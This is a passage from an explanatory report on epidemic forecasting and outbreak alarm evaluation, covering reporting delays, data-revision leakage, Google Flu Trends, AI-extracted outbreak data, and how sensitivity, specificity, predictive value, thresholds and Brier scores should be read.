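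A model can include holidays as an input, but it has only one Christmas a year to learn from, and flu is often rising quickly at that time. Delays also differ between places. If one region sends 80% of its reports on time and another sends 40%, correcting both counts with the average of 60% makes the first region's count a third too high and the second's a third too low. One method in the 2025 nowcasting paper avoids this by letting each reporting region in Brazil have its own delays.

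### Testing a model on corrected data

By the end of a season, most late reports have arrived and agencies have corrected many errors. A developer who downloads the data at that point gets weekly counts of 100, 120, 144 and 173. If the developer simulates a forecast made after the third week, the model starts from 144, a number no forecaster had at the time. This is a form of leakage, and it can occur even in a rolling-origin test that keeps the dates in order.

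The remedy is an archive that stores each published version of the data with its date:

| Week in which people fell ill | Count published after week 3 | Count published after week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 86 | 144 |
| 4 | | 104 |

To test a forecast made after week 3 fairly, the developer should give the model only the middle column. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) calls this simulated real-time forecasting. The developer should still score the forecast against the final counts, because a hospital has to treat every patient, including those whose reports arrive late.

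Economists have the same problem with figures such as national output, and call each published version a vintage. *Forecasting* (2020), a general reference, warns that using revised data may exaggerate a model's performance, and describes training on early vintages. In the flu example, a model trained on final counts learns that each week has 1.2 times as many cases as the last, so it forecasts 103 from the incomplete count of 86. A model trained on first-published counts learns that next week's final count is usually twice this week's first figure, so it forecasts 172. Training on first-published counts corrects for delay without a separate nowcast, but it also depends on delays staying the same.

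Archiving only the case counts may not be enough. *Back2Future* (2021) points out that agencies also revised the other input data for COVID-19 models, whereas most earlier work had considered only revisions to the quantity being forecast.

#### How much difference it makes

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured the effect of data revisions in a prominent example. Google's paper on AI-written scientific software had reported a mean WIS of 25.9 for its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25, 11% better than the 29.1 of CDC's ensemble. But Google made its forecasts afterwards from final data, while the teams in CDC's ensemble used the figures available each week.

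Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count later changed. Relative WIS here compares Google's score with that of CDC's ensemble:

| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's model had a large advantage over the ensemble where the counts were revised most, but none where they were barely revised. The forecasts dated December 28, 2024, in the middle of the holidays, accounted for 28% of the total difference in scores. In the nine cases out of 1,430 with the largest revisions, the ensemble's mean weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 189 and Google's was 88.

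Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The pattern strongly supports this conclusion, but the "virtually the entire" part relies heavily on the first row of the table. States whose counts need no correction may be unusual in other ways, and two good models may perform equally well in quiet weeks whatever data they use. Rerunning Google's system on the figures first published each week would be a more direct test. Google's system succeeded in real time the following season, but this does not contradict the finding because the company had substantially changed its method by then.

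This error can be large compared with the differences between good models. The 11% gain in the example would have been enough to change the order of the leading teams in many seasons. Bracher and Funk write that retrospective studies using the forecast hubs' archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data as they stood when the forecasts were made, and they consider live forecasting the best test.

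### When the way of counting changes

Late reports eventually arrive, but the effect of a change in testing stays in the data permanently. Suppose a city has 1,000 new infections every week and detects 10% of them. If it opens more test sites and detects 20%, recorded cases rise from 100 to 200. A model may forecast 400 for the following week, even though the epidemic hasn't grown.

Dividing cases by the number of tests does not fully solve this. If the city carried out 1,000 tests before the change and 2,500 after it, the share of positive tests would fall from 10% to 8%, because the extra tests went to people who were less likely to be infected. Infections would wrongly appear to have doubled based on the case count, or to have fallen by a fifth based on the positive share.

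A change in the case definition can change the count from one day to the next. Suppose an agency that required a laboratory test starts accepting a doctor's diagnosis, and adds a backlog of 300 patients to a day with 50 new cases. An outlier filter like the one in SpatialEpiBench might remove the jump to 350, but it would not remove the higher daily counts that follow, because the agency now counts more patients every day.

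Reporting rules can also change what doctors write down. *Big data in mental health research* describes how this happened with depression. When recording a formal diagnosis began to trigger a series of prompts and demands on the doctor, many doctors entered alternatives such as "low mood" instead, though they treated patients as before. Their records came to show far less depression than national surveys did. Extra paperwork for a flu diagnosis could have the same effect, and collecting more of the same records would not reveal it.

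Developers can add an input that marks the date of a rule change, but the model needs data from after that date to estimate the effect, so its first few forecasts under the new rules will still be unreliable. Hospital admissions may be less sensitive to public testing than case counts, but hospitals also change how many patients they test. CDC listed reduced testing among the possible reasons for the low COVID-19 peak in the winter of 2025–26. A forecaster who cannot separate the effect of reduced testing from a real decline will not know what to expect the next winter.

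### Interruptions in US reporting

The US government required hospitals to report COVID-19 data from autumn 2020 until spring 2024, and Fierce Healthcare reported that CDC used the data in its forecasting. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued a memo making reporting of COVID-19, influenza and RSV mandatory from November 1, 2024. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) leaves out data from April 27 to October 31, 2024 because of the gap in the requirement.

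The six-month gap in mandatory reports was a bigger loss for COVID-19 than for flu, because most of it fell outside flu season but COVID-19 had a wave that summer. A model trained only on those reports would have no record of the wave and might underestimate how much COVID-19 spreads in summer.

The federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 interrupted publication again. CDC's last weekly flu report before the shutdown covered the week ending September 20, according to *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season* in Becker's Hospital Review. The next report came nearly two months later and recorded 1,665 people admitted to hospital with flu in the week ending November 8, according to *ED flu visits rise in children* in the same publication.

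Some states could partly fill the gap. News From The States reported that Texas relied on its own surveillance for most measures but no longer received federal data on new COVID-19 and RSV deaths. North Carolina still had its own wastewater data but lacked CDC's usual guidance. By mid-November, CDC had resumed its flu report, but the national wastewater data had not changed since before the shutdown, according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025).

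By December 10, CDC's chart of flu admissions again showed weekly counts going back to October. The completed series is useful for training future models but can make tests of them misleading. A developer who uses it to simulate a mid-October forecast will give the model several weeks of counts that CDC had not yet published. CDC's evaluation of the 2025–26 season began on November 22, so its scores do not measure how well forecasters would have performed during the blackout.

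Hospital reporting remained incomplete after the shutdown. On December 10, fewer than 80% of hospitals had submitted complete data for the latest week, both nationally and in 29 states. In CDC's update of February 11, 2026, 26 states were still below 80%. CDC warned both times that low reporting "could impact forecast validity". CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) still included the warning after an update in October 2026.

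The December 10 forecast was much too low, with a range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending December 27, when the actual number was more than 40,000. Incomplete reports may have contributed by making the starting point too low. To explain the whole error, the reports would have had to omit about a third of admissions. Flu was also spreading faster than the models predicted, and the published figures do not show how much of the error came from each cause.

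### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current levels of influenza-like illness from internet searches. It aimed to compensate for a two-week lag in official statistics, according to *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance tools, reports that Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. A linear model turned the frequency of those searches into an estimate of doctor visits. Google initially reported 97% accuracy and expanded the service to 29 countries.

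Google Flu Trends had its first major failure in 2009, when it missed the first US wave of the H1N1 pandemic. Google recalibrated the model, which then estimated the second wave more accurately. In the 2012–13 season, it overestimated flu and placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Its estimate at the peak was more than 140% too high. Google recalibrated it again but stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

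News coverage is one likely cause of the overestimates. When flu is in the headlines, healthy people search for it too. People also search for the same symptoms when they have other illnesses. The model was trained on the relation between searches and doctor visits in ordinary years, and it could not detect that this relation had changed.

The choice of queries was another weakness. *Modernizing the Methods and Analytics Curricula for Health Science Doctoral Programs* notes that Google matched its 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, and that observers partly attributed the failure to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns. If all 1,152 points were independent, the best of 50 million random series would have a correlation of about 0.16 with flu. But flu levels in neighbouring weeks and regions are very similar, so the points are not independent. If they were equivalent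 to only 20 independent points, the best random series would have a correlation of about 0.9. Searches for anything popular in winter could therefore match flu closely without any connection to it.

The best-known critique, by the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues in 2014, also blamed Google's changes to its search engine, which affected what people searched for. More broadly, they complained that most of the big data that had attracted attention were "not the output of instruments designed to produce valid and reliable data" (quoted in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*).

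*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because Lazer and colleagues published their study after an anomalous season in which the system's errors were much larger than any before. This is a reasonable defence of its average accuracy, but it is less reassuring to a health department, which needs the system most in an unusual season. Google Flu Trends had also failed in the 2009 pandemic.

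Later models mostly use searches to supplement official data, not replace them. Rodríguez and colleagues describe models that use search terms chosen by experts, which makes an accidental match less likely. ARGO, published by Harvard University researchers in 2015, combines searches with the CDC's recent counts and re-estimates the weight of each search term every week. If a news story causes a surge in searches, the official counts help keep the estimate down, and the next update can reduce the weight of the misleading terms. This correction is still delayed because the official counts arrive late.

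### Outbreak reports compiled by AI

Language models can now extract outbreak data from written reports, many of which never reach a case database in a usable form. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has tested this on WHO's Disease Outbreak News and on ProMED, which circulates outbreak reports. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) reported that AI could help gather scattered information faster than manual review, but described the research as exploratory and said that human oversight was essential before anyone used such tools in real surveillance.

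According to the Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a technical report from July 2026, language models can invent facts and are slow to take in new knowledge, and unequal data could reinforce existing differences in health. The researchers combined several language models to make the results more reliable, as they also did in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025). This helps when one model misreads a number that the others read correctly, but not when the source report is wrong or a country has published no report.

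Developers can also restrict what the AI writes. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) includes instructions for writing outbreak reports that require the model to base every descriptive claim on the records supplied and to state what is missing from them. This should discourage invented facts, but a model that follows the instructions can still repeat an error in the records.

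Small extraction errors can produce false growth. Suppose one bulletin reports 40 cases and the next reports a total of 65. If the AI treats both as new cases, the database will show 105 cases in total, with 65 new cases in the second week instead of 25. Faster compilation is useful for alerting an epidemiologist who will check the reports, but a forecasting model needs cleaner data.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

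*EpiFlow* simulated delays of one and two weeks in wastewater data and found that adding the data still improved forecasts, though by less than when they arrived on time. Unlike case counts, wastewater data do not depend on how many people see a doctor or take a test.

*EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses outside evidence and combines it with a pool of forecasting models. Its error was on average 9.68% lower than the second-best method's on Chinese data and 14.04% lower on US data, though some of the gain may come from using several models rather than from the added evidence. In one test, it forecast a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before officials issued an outbreak notice. This is encouraging, but it is only one outbreak, and the lead time is real only if the case counts the system used were already available when it made the forecast.

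Whether another source helps depends on what kind of error it has. For N sources with independent random errors of typical size σ and a shared bias b, the typical error of their average is:

√(b² + σ² / N)

Averaging more estimates reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If news coverage makes every search-based estimate of flu visits 30 too high, and each estimate also has a random error of 20, a single estimate has a typical error of about 36. Averaging 100 of them reduces that only to about 30. One unbiased source with a random error of 20 would be more accurate than the average of all 100. Google Flu Trends had an enormous number of searches, and more searches from the same users would not have corrected its overestimates.

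The data sources most worth adding to a model are those whose errors have different causes, as errors in wastewater and hospital records usually do. Even these sources can become unavailable at the same time if one agency publishes them all. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, October 7* (2025) charts seven sources of US COVID-19 data together. Four came from the CDC, including hospital, emergency department and wastewater data, and none of those four was available after September 20.

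## What sensitivity and specificity show about an outbreak alarm

A health department can use a forecast that is somewhat wrong, but it must either act on an outbreak alarm or wait. Researchers usually validate alarms by sensitivity, the share of outbreaks that trigger an alarm, and specificity, the share of outbreak-free periods without an alarm. Even when both are at least 90%, most alarms can be false if outbreaks are rare.

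Sensitivity and specificity are useful because they separately measure the two mistakes officials care about, missed outbreaks and false alarms. They also expose a useless system, since one that never raises an alarm has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. Neither depends arithmetically on how common outbreaks are, because sensitivity is calculated only from outbreak periods and specificity only from the others.

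This lets researchers compare very different kinds of alarm, as long as they hold one of the two measures fixed. The 21 algorithms that Bédubourg and Le Strat tested had false-positive rates from 0.7% to 59.9%, so their sensitivities alone do not show which was best. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) solved this problem by comparing ten methods at a specificity of 95%. They added simulated outbreaks to two years of real emergency department records from New York City. The best method, a type of exponential smoothing, detected 19% of the outbreaks. A cumulative-sum chart detected fewer than 2%, which is worse than an alarm that goes off at random on 5% of days.

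The task was hard because most of the simulated outbreaks were small. Those involving respiratory illness added an average of 20 visits a day to a usual total of about 800. The comparison was fair, with every method set to the same false-alarm rate. Different rates would have made the results much harder to interpret.

### How often an alarm is right

An alarm that monitors 100 districts for ten weeks covers 1,000 district-weeks. If 20 of them have an outbreak, an alarm with a sensitivity of 90% detects 18 and misses two. With a specificity of 95%, it also goes off in 5% of the other 980, or 49 times. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value is 27%.

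The alarm's accuracy is 94.9%, while a system that never raised an alarm would score 98%. When the alarm does not go off, there is no outbreak 99.8% of the time, but this offers only limited reassurance because 98% of all weeks have no outbreak.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common outbreaks are:

| Outbreaks in 1,000 district-weeks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
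|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

A short formula gives the same results:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of an outbreak × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, an alarm multiplies the odds of an outbreak by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Starting odds of 20 to 980 become 18 to 49, a probability of 27%. When outbreaks are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts false alarms from 49 to about 10 and raises the share of alarms that are correct to 65%, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% raises that share only to 29%.

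The number of false alarms also depends on how many places an agency monitors. In a week when 400 districts have no outbreak, a specificity of 95% produces an average of 20 false alarms. The agency could wait for two consecutive weeks above the threshold, which would delay alarms by a week. This would cut the average from 20 to one if false alarms in successive weeks were unrelated, but they are often related because a backlog of reports or a run of hot weather can last for several weeks.

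At a given specificity, an alarm that runs more often produces more false alarms. At 95% specificity, in a place with no outbreaks, a weekly alarm produces two or three false alarms a year and a daily one produces about 18. The New York alarms ran daily, and for each of the ten methods, fewer than 7% of alarms were correct.

#### An alarm for US counties

*Evaluation of a Parsimonious COVID-19 Outbreak Prediction Model* (Gupta, Grannis and Kasthurirathne, 2021) reports much better results for a system that uses fixed rules, not machine learning, and flags outbreaks already under way. The system compares a county's cases per person over the past seven days with a threshold that depends on the county's population. Gupta and colleagues added population bands below 100,000 people because rates are more volatile in small counties. A county also triggers the alarm if it has more than 12 cases in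 a day and that count is four standard deviations above its average.

They set the thresholds on data from March to August 2020 and tested them on September and October:

| State | Days with an outbreak | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 22.6% | 92.3% | 95.6% | 85.0% |
| Iowa | 20.2% | 90.1% | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| California | 14.4% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 97.0% |

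Gupta and colleagues did count false alarms, and few of their alarms were false. But Indiana's sensitivity and specificity are close to those in the example where only 27% of alarms were right. The main difference is that outbreaks were about ten times as common in Indiana as in the example. From March to August, only 3.9% of county-days there were outbreak days, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 46% of alarms would have been right.

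The random-forest dengue alarm in *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 76%, and 69% of its alarms were right (its positive predictive value). These figures imply that about 39% of the district-months in its 2022 test were high-case months. The 75th-percentile threshold would suggest only 25%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 53% of alarms would have been right. If the event occurred in 2% of months, about 7% of alarms would have been right.

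An alarm system can still be useful when only a small share of its alarms are correct. Being right one time in four may be acceptable if officials respond to each alarm by phoning a clinic, but probably not if they respond by spraying a whole district with insecticide.

### Choosing the threshold

Most alarms go off when a number, such as a case count or a predicted probability, crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold to reach a specificity of 99% in the example would normally reduce sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the alarm would detect 12 outbreaks with about 10 false alarms, and 55% of its alarms would be right.

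Singh, Md. Iderus and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Dengue Surveillance Thresholds in Malaysia*, measured this trade-off on 260 weeks of national data, of which they classified 42 as outbreak weeks. Their best alarm goes off when cases exceed both the previous week's count and a threshold based on the same week in three earlier years. They set the threshold at the average plus some multiple of the standard deviation, calculated on a log scale:

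| Standard deviations above average | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 76% | 29% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 35% | 79% |
| 1 | 56% | 87% | 40% | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 98% | 67% | 88% |

Anyone who chose the threshold by accuracy would pick the one in the last row, which misses more than three quarters of outbreak weeks. A system that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 84%, higher than the accuracy in any of the first three rows.

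A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen outbreak week has a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen outbreak-free week. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect alarm. The area helps compare methods before anyone has picked a threshold, but it includes thresholds that no agency would use. For example, at a specificity of 50%, 400 outbreak-free districts would produce 200 false alarms a week.

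Singh and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 standard deviations because it had the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), at 0.43. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, which implies a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable. In their data, one point of sensitivity is 0.42 of a week and one point of specificity is 2.18 weeks, so choosing by the index means accepting about five false alarms to catch one more outbreak week. In the example with 20 outbreaks in 1,000 district-weeks, it would mean accepting 49.

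#### Setting the threshold by cost

It is better to state the costs openly. Let C be the cost of responding when there is no outbreak, and B the amount that a response saves when there is one. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of an outbreak exceeds:

C / (C + B)

In *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* (2014), Andersson, Faverjon and colleagues applied this reasoning to horses in France, where nervous symptoms can be an early sign of West Nile virus. They assumed that an unnecessary response would cost €0.5 million. Responding to a medium-sized winter outbreak would reduce losses from €5.3 million to €4.1 million, so officials should act if the probability of an outbreak is above 29%. Responding to a large spring outbreak would reduce losses from €10.1 million to €6.3 million, which lowers the threshold to 12%.

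The same report can then justify different decisions in different seasons. Suppose five horses have nervous symptoms in one week, which would set off an alarm fixed at five horses in any season. In winter, when the mosquitoes that spread the virus are less active, Andersson and colleagues put the odds of an outbreak at about 1 to 1,070 before any reports arrive. Five cases are 20 times as likely with an outbreak as without one, which raises the probability to about 2%, so officials should wait. In spring, the odds before any reports are 1 to 60, and five cases are 59 times as likely with an outbreak as without one. That raises the probability to 49%, so officials should act.

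This exercise used simulated outbreaks and costs based on expert opinion, so its exact thresholds should not be applied elsewhere. Its advantage is that officials can see and dispute the assumptions. When researchers report only a sensitivity and a specificity, someone has already chosen a threshold, often without saying which costs it suits.

### What counts as an outbreak

Neither measure means anything until someone has defined an outbreak, and the definition can change both without any change in the alarm. Imagine an alarm that goes off in 12 of 100 weeks:

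| An outbreak week has more than | Outbreak weeks | Outbreak weeks with an alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases | 25 | 12 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 cases | 10 | 10 | 100% | 98% | 83% |
| 150 cases | 4 | 4 | 100% | 92% | 33% |

A developer who could choose the definition after seeing the results would probably choose 100 cases.

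Real outbreak definitions vary at least this much. *Sharing experiences*, a comparison of dengue surveillance in ten countries, found a fairly consistent national definition in only six. In Brazil, a local outbreak meant more than 300 cases per 100,000 people, or more than 150 in a town of 50,000. In Mexico and Malaysia, two connected cases could count as one.

*Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable* (Brady, Smith and colleagues, 2015) applied 102 outbreak definitions to the same monthly dengue data from Brazil's 27 states. Most of the definitions set a threshold one or two standard deviations above the number of cases expected from past data. They differ in how many past years they use, whether they leave out earlier outbreak years, and whether cases must stay above the threshold for one, two or three months.

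Even after Brady and colleagues set aside the most extreme 5% of definitions, the number of outbreaks in one state could differ by as many as ten between two definitions. The share of all cases classed as part of an outbreak could differ by 65 percentage points. In three outbreaks they examined closely, the starting date varied by up to seven or eight months. An alarm that seems two months early under one definition could therefore be several months late under another.

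Adopting one national definition would not fully solve this problem. When Brady and colleagues applied a single definition to every state, it picked out brief, minor rises in some states and long epidemics in others. A sensitivity of 90% would therefore not mean the same thing in every state.

The definition of an outbreak can also be too similar to the rule that triggers the alarm. Singh and colleagues counted a week as an outbreak week if cases had risen twice in a row and were at least 10% higher than two weeks earlier. This definition includes a rise from 100 to 105 to 112 cases but excludes a steady 2,000 cases a week. Their best alarm also requires cases to have risen since the previous week, and they acknowledge that this overlap may have favoured the alarm.

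In the US county study, one expert looked at each county's case counts and population and decided which days belonged to an outbreak. The alarm used the same two kinds of data, so the test mainly shows that simple rules can reproduce an expert's judgment. That could still save a state a lot of work, but agreement with an independent measure, such as a rise in hospital admissions, would be stronger evidence that the alarm detects outbreaks.

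#### Large outbreaks are easier to detect

A single sensitivity figure also depends on the size of the outbreaks in the test. *A case-association cluster detection and visualisation tool* (Sansom, Copley and colleagues, 2013) introduces an alarm for Legionnaires' disease, a lung infection people catch by inhaling contaminated water droplets. For each pair of cases, the method calculates the probability that an unrelated case would occur so close in place and time. It groups cases for which this probability is low and raises an alarm when a group is large enough.

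Sansom and colleagues simulated weekly use of the method on records from England and Wales from 1988 to 2007:

| Cases needed for an alarm | Sensitivity, outbreaks of 3 or more | Sensitivity, outbreaks of 5 or more | Outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 95% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 7.4% |
| 5 | – | 57% | 1.2% |

They considered three cases the best compromise. At that setting, sensitivity was seven points higher for outbreaks of five or more cases than for those of three or more, but there were only 21 and 48 such outbreaks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A separate analysis gives better evidence that size matters. The method correctly grouped together 85% of an outbreak's cases for outbreaks of two or more cases, and 94% for those of ten or more.

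The study counted false alarms properly. Its false-alarm rate of 7.4% amounts to about 70 weeks with a false alarm over nearly 20 years, compared with 42 outbreaks detected.

Some of these alarms may not have been false. The method grouped 17 cases from the East Midlands in August and September 2006 that health officials had recorded as unrelated. Three of the patients had *Legionella* bacteria in their water at home, but nobody could test whether the strains matched. If the cases did share a source, the alarm correctly detected an outbreak that the official record missed.

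### Whether the warning comes in time

Suppose one alarm system goes off in the first week of a ten-week outbreak and another in the eighth. If researchers count an outbreak as detected whenever an alarm goes off during it, both systems have a sensitivity of 100%, though the later alarm is almost useless.

Scoring every day separately helps, but it can still hide a late alarm. In the US county study, outbreaks in Indiana lasted an average of 19 days during the test, so an alarm with 92% sensitivity missed about a day and a half per outbreak. In California it missed nearly four days. Gupta and colleagues note that their seven-day case rate was slow to react when outbreaks began, so many of the missed days were probably the first ones, when a warning is most valuable.

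Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues (2025), in *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, measured the timeliness of an alarm that uses clinic visits for dengue-like illness to anticipate outbreaks in official case reports across Brazil's 5,570 municipalities. The alarm goes off when visits are unusually high compared with the previous weeks. It detected 76.6% of outbreaks, including some only after they had begun. Warnings came before the official data showed an outbreak in only 48.5% of cases.

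In those figures, an outbreak is 100 reported cases per 100,000 people over eight weeks. When Santos-Silva and colleagues raised the threshold to 300, the share of outbreaks with an early warning increased to 68.4%. At least part of this gain is automatic, because reported cases take longer to reach 300 than 100, so the same warning comes earlier relative to the official start of the outbreak.

Only 36.5% of the warnings were associated with an outbreak. The method does not adjust for season, so it can trigger a warning during an ordinary seasonal rise. Sensitivity was 90% in municipalities with more than 100,000 people and 75% in those with up to 50,000, while the share of warnings associated with an outbreak was about the same in both groups.

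*Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* measures delay both as the number of days to the first alarm and as the share of an outbreak's cases that have occurred by then. The share of cases is often more informative, because a ten-day delay matters much more in a fast outbreak than in a slow one.

An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the time to detection against the number of false alarms. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* counts the time to detection as zero if an alarm has already gone off before the outbreak begins. A system that raised an alarm every day would therefore have a detection time of zero, so it is essential to look at both measures.

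*Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* weights each detection by the share of lives it would save. The study simulated anthrax attacks and gave zero weight to detection on the tenth day or later, because doctors would have noticed the attack by then anyway. Suppose one alarm detects nine of ten attacks, but so late that each warning saves 20% of the lives at risk, while another detects six and saves 70% each time. The late alarm has the higher ordinary sensitivity, at 90% against 60%, but weighting lowers it to 18% and the early alarm to 42%.

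### Telling a false alarm from a prevented outbreak

The World Health Organization's Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue combines case data with weather data and, in some places, counts of mosquito eggs. It estimates the probability that cases will exceed the expected range in the coming weeks and raises an alarm when that probability rises above a cut-off.

*Early warning and response system (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Hussain-Alkhateeb, Kroeger and colleagues, 2018) tested EWARS on past data from Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico. Depending on the country and the input, sensitivity ranged from 50% to 100% and positive predictive value from 40% to 88%. Adding inputs did not reliably help. In Brazil, 88% of alarms based on rainfall alone were right, compared with 40% of those based on five inputs.

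Hussain-Alkhateeb and colleagues counted false alarms as a share of all alarms, which is what a health officer deciding whether to respond most needs to know. But they did not report specificity, so readers cannot tell how often a district without an outbreak would face a false alarm. *Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks* (Sanchez Tejeda, Benitez Valladares and colleagues, 2023) cites a sensitivity of 97% and a positive predictive value of 68% from a later retrospective study. Those figures are compatible with a specificity of 89% if a fifth of weeks have outbreaks, or 98% if one in 20 does.

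A more serious reason for caution is that users of EWARS choose the alarm cut-off and the definition of an outbreak that give the highest sensitivity and positive predictive value. As the example with 60, 100 and 150 cases showed, changing the definition can improve these scores even if the warnings are no better.

The best results also come from places with unusually good data. One Mexican evaluation had a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 83%, but Santos-Silva and colleagues note that it covered only nine of 137 endemic regions because the others lacked some of the input data.

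*The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS-TDR) for dengue outbreaks* reports that EWARS gave warnings of dengue outbreaks in Colombia three to five weeks ahead. That is enough time to remove standing water and treat mosquito breeding sites.

An alarm can look false because the response to it prevented the outbreak. Twenty Mexican districts used EWARS in real time in 2017. Alarms went off in 11 of them, and outbreaks followed in only two. Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks*, credit mosquito control with preventing outbreaks in the other nine. Teams there treated significantly more breeding sites and sprayed around more cases than teams in the two districts with outbreaks, where the response also started late.

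Counting only the two of the 11 districts that had outbreaks would give a positive predictive value of 18%. If 68% of the alarms would have come true without a response, seven or eight of the districts should have had outbreaks, so the response would have prevented five or six. The data are equally consistent with this explanation and with most of the alarms having been false. Districts were not assigned to stronger or weaker control at random, and two outbreaks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues call for more robust studies. They also left the nine districts without alarms out of their analysis, so it cannot show how many outbreaks the system missed.

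Health ministries could separate the two explanations by, for example, randomly assigning half the districts with alarms to the usual control measures and half to stronger ones. They could also keep recording the predicted probabilities and check whether outbreaks were more common where the probability was high but the response was weak.

### A warning system without a count of false alarms

*EpiGuard*, the AI system with a pool of forecasting models, sorts diseases into four risk levels: OK, WATCH, WARNING and CRITICAL. Its main evaluation measures only forecast error, so it does not count correct warnings, false warnings or missed outbreaks. The cyclosporiasis example shows one early warning, but a system that warned constantly would also give some early warnings.

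The rules for the levels could make false alarms common. Where there is enough past data, a disease is rated CRITICAL if its latest count is at or above the 90th percentile of its history, or if the forecast exceeds the highest count on record. A latest count at or above the 75th percentile is rated at least WARNING, and one at or above the median is rated at least WATCH. If the future resembles the past, each disease will be CRITICAL in at least 10% of weeks and at WARNING or above in at least 25%. A country tracking 50 diseases would then average at least five CRITICAL ratings a week, even if nothing unusual were happening.

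The rule would do worse on rare diseases. If a disease has no cases in more than 90% of weeks, its 90th percentile is zero. Even a week with no cases is then "at or above" the 90th percentile, so the rule as published would always rate the disease CRITICAL. The working platform may handle such series differently, but counting false alarms would have revealed the problem.

A side experiment came closer to testing warnings by predicting whether a disease would return to US states that had reported no cases for several weeks. The researchers measured average precision, which is the positive predictive value averaged over a range of thresholds and therefore penalises false alarms. It improved by 24.8% when they added national disease activity and flight connections to the state's own history. This suggests that the extra data are useful, but a relative improvement does not show how many predictions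 were right, and the experiment did not test the four risk levels.

### Scoring the probability and the size

An alarm leaves out the predicted probability of an outbreak, which models often produce. With a cut-off of 50%, probabilities of 51% and 99% trigger the same alarm, so sensitivity and specificity don't distinguish between them. Officials might respond very differently to the two if they saw the probabilities.

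The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, uses the probability itself:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

For the Brier score, the outcome is 1 if an outbreak occurs and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If no outbreak occurs, a forecast of 51% scores 0.26 and a forecast of 99% scores 0.98. Like WIS, the Brier score is proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

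For the 1,000 district-weeks, always forecasting the average risk of 2% gives a Brier score of 0.0196. If officials treat the alarm as a certainty, reading it as 100% when it is on and 0% when it is off, the score is 0.051, more than twice as bad. If the system instead reports the true frequencies, 27% when the alarm is on and 0.2% when it is off, the score is 0.0152, which is 23% better than the constant forecast. Sensitivity and specificity are identical in both versions of the alarm.

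When outbreaks are rare, even a constant forecast of the average risk gets a low Brier score, so a score of 0.02 can sound impressive while being no better than that forecast. Researchers should therefore report the improvement over the constant forecast. The score also does not account for the harm an error could cause, since it penalises a 30% forecast equally whether the outbreak would be mild or deadly.

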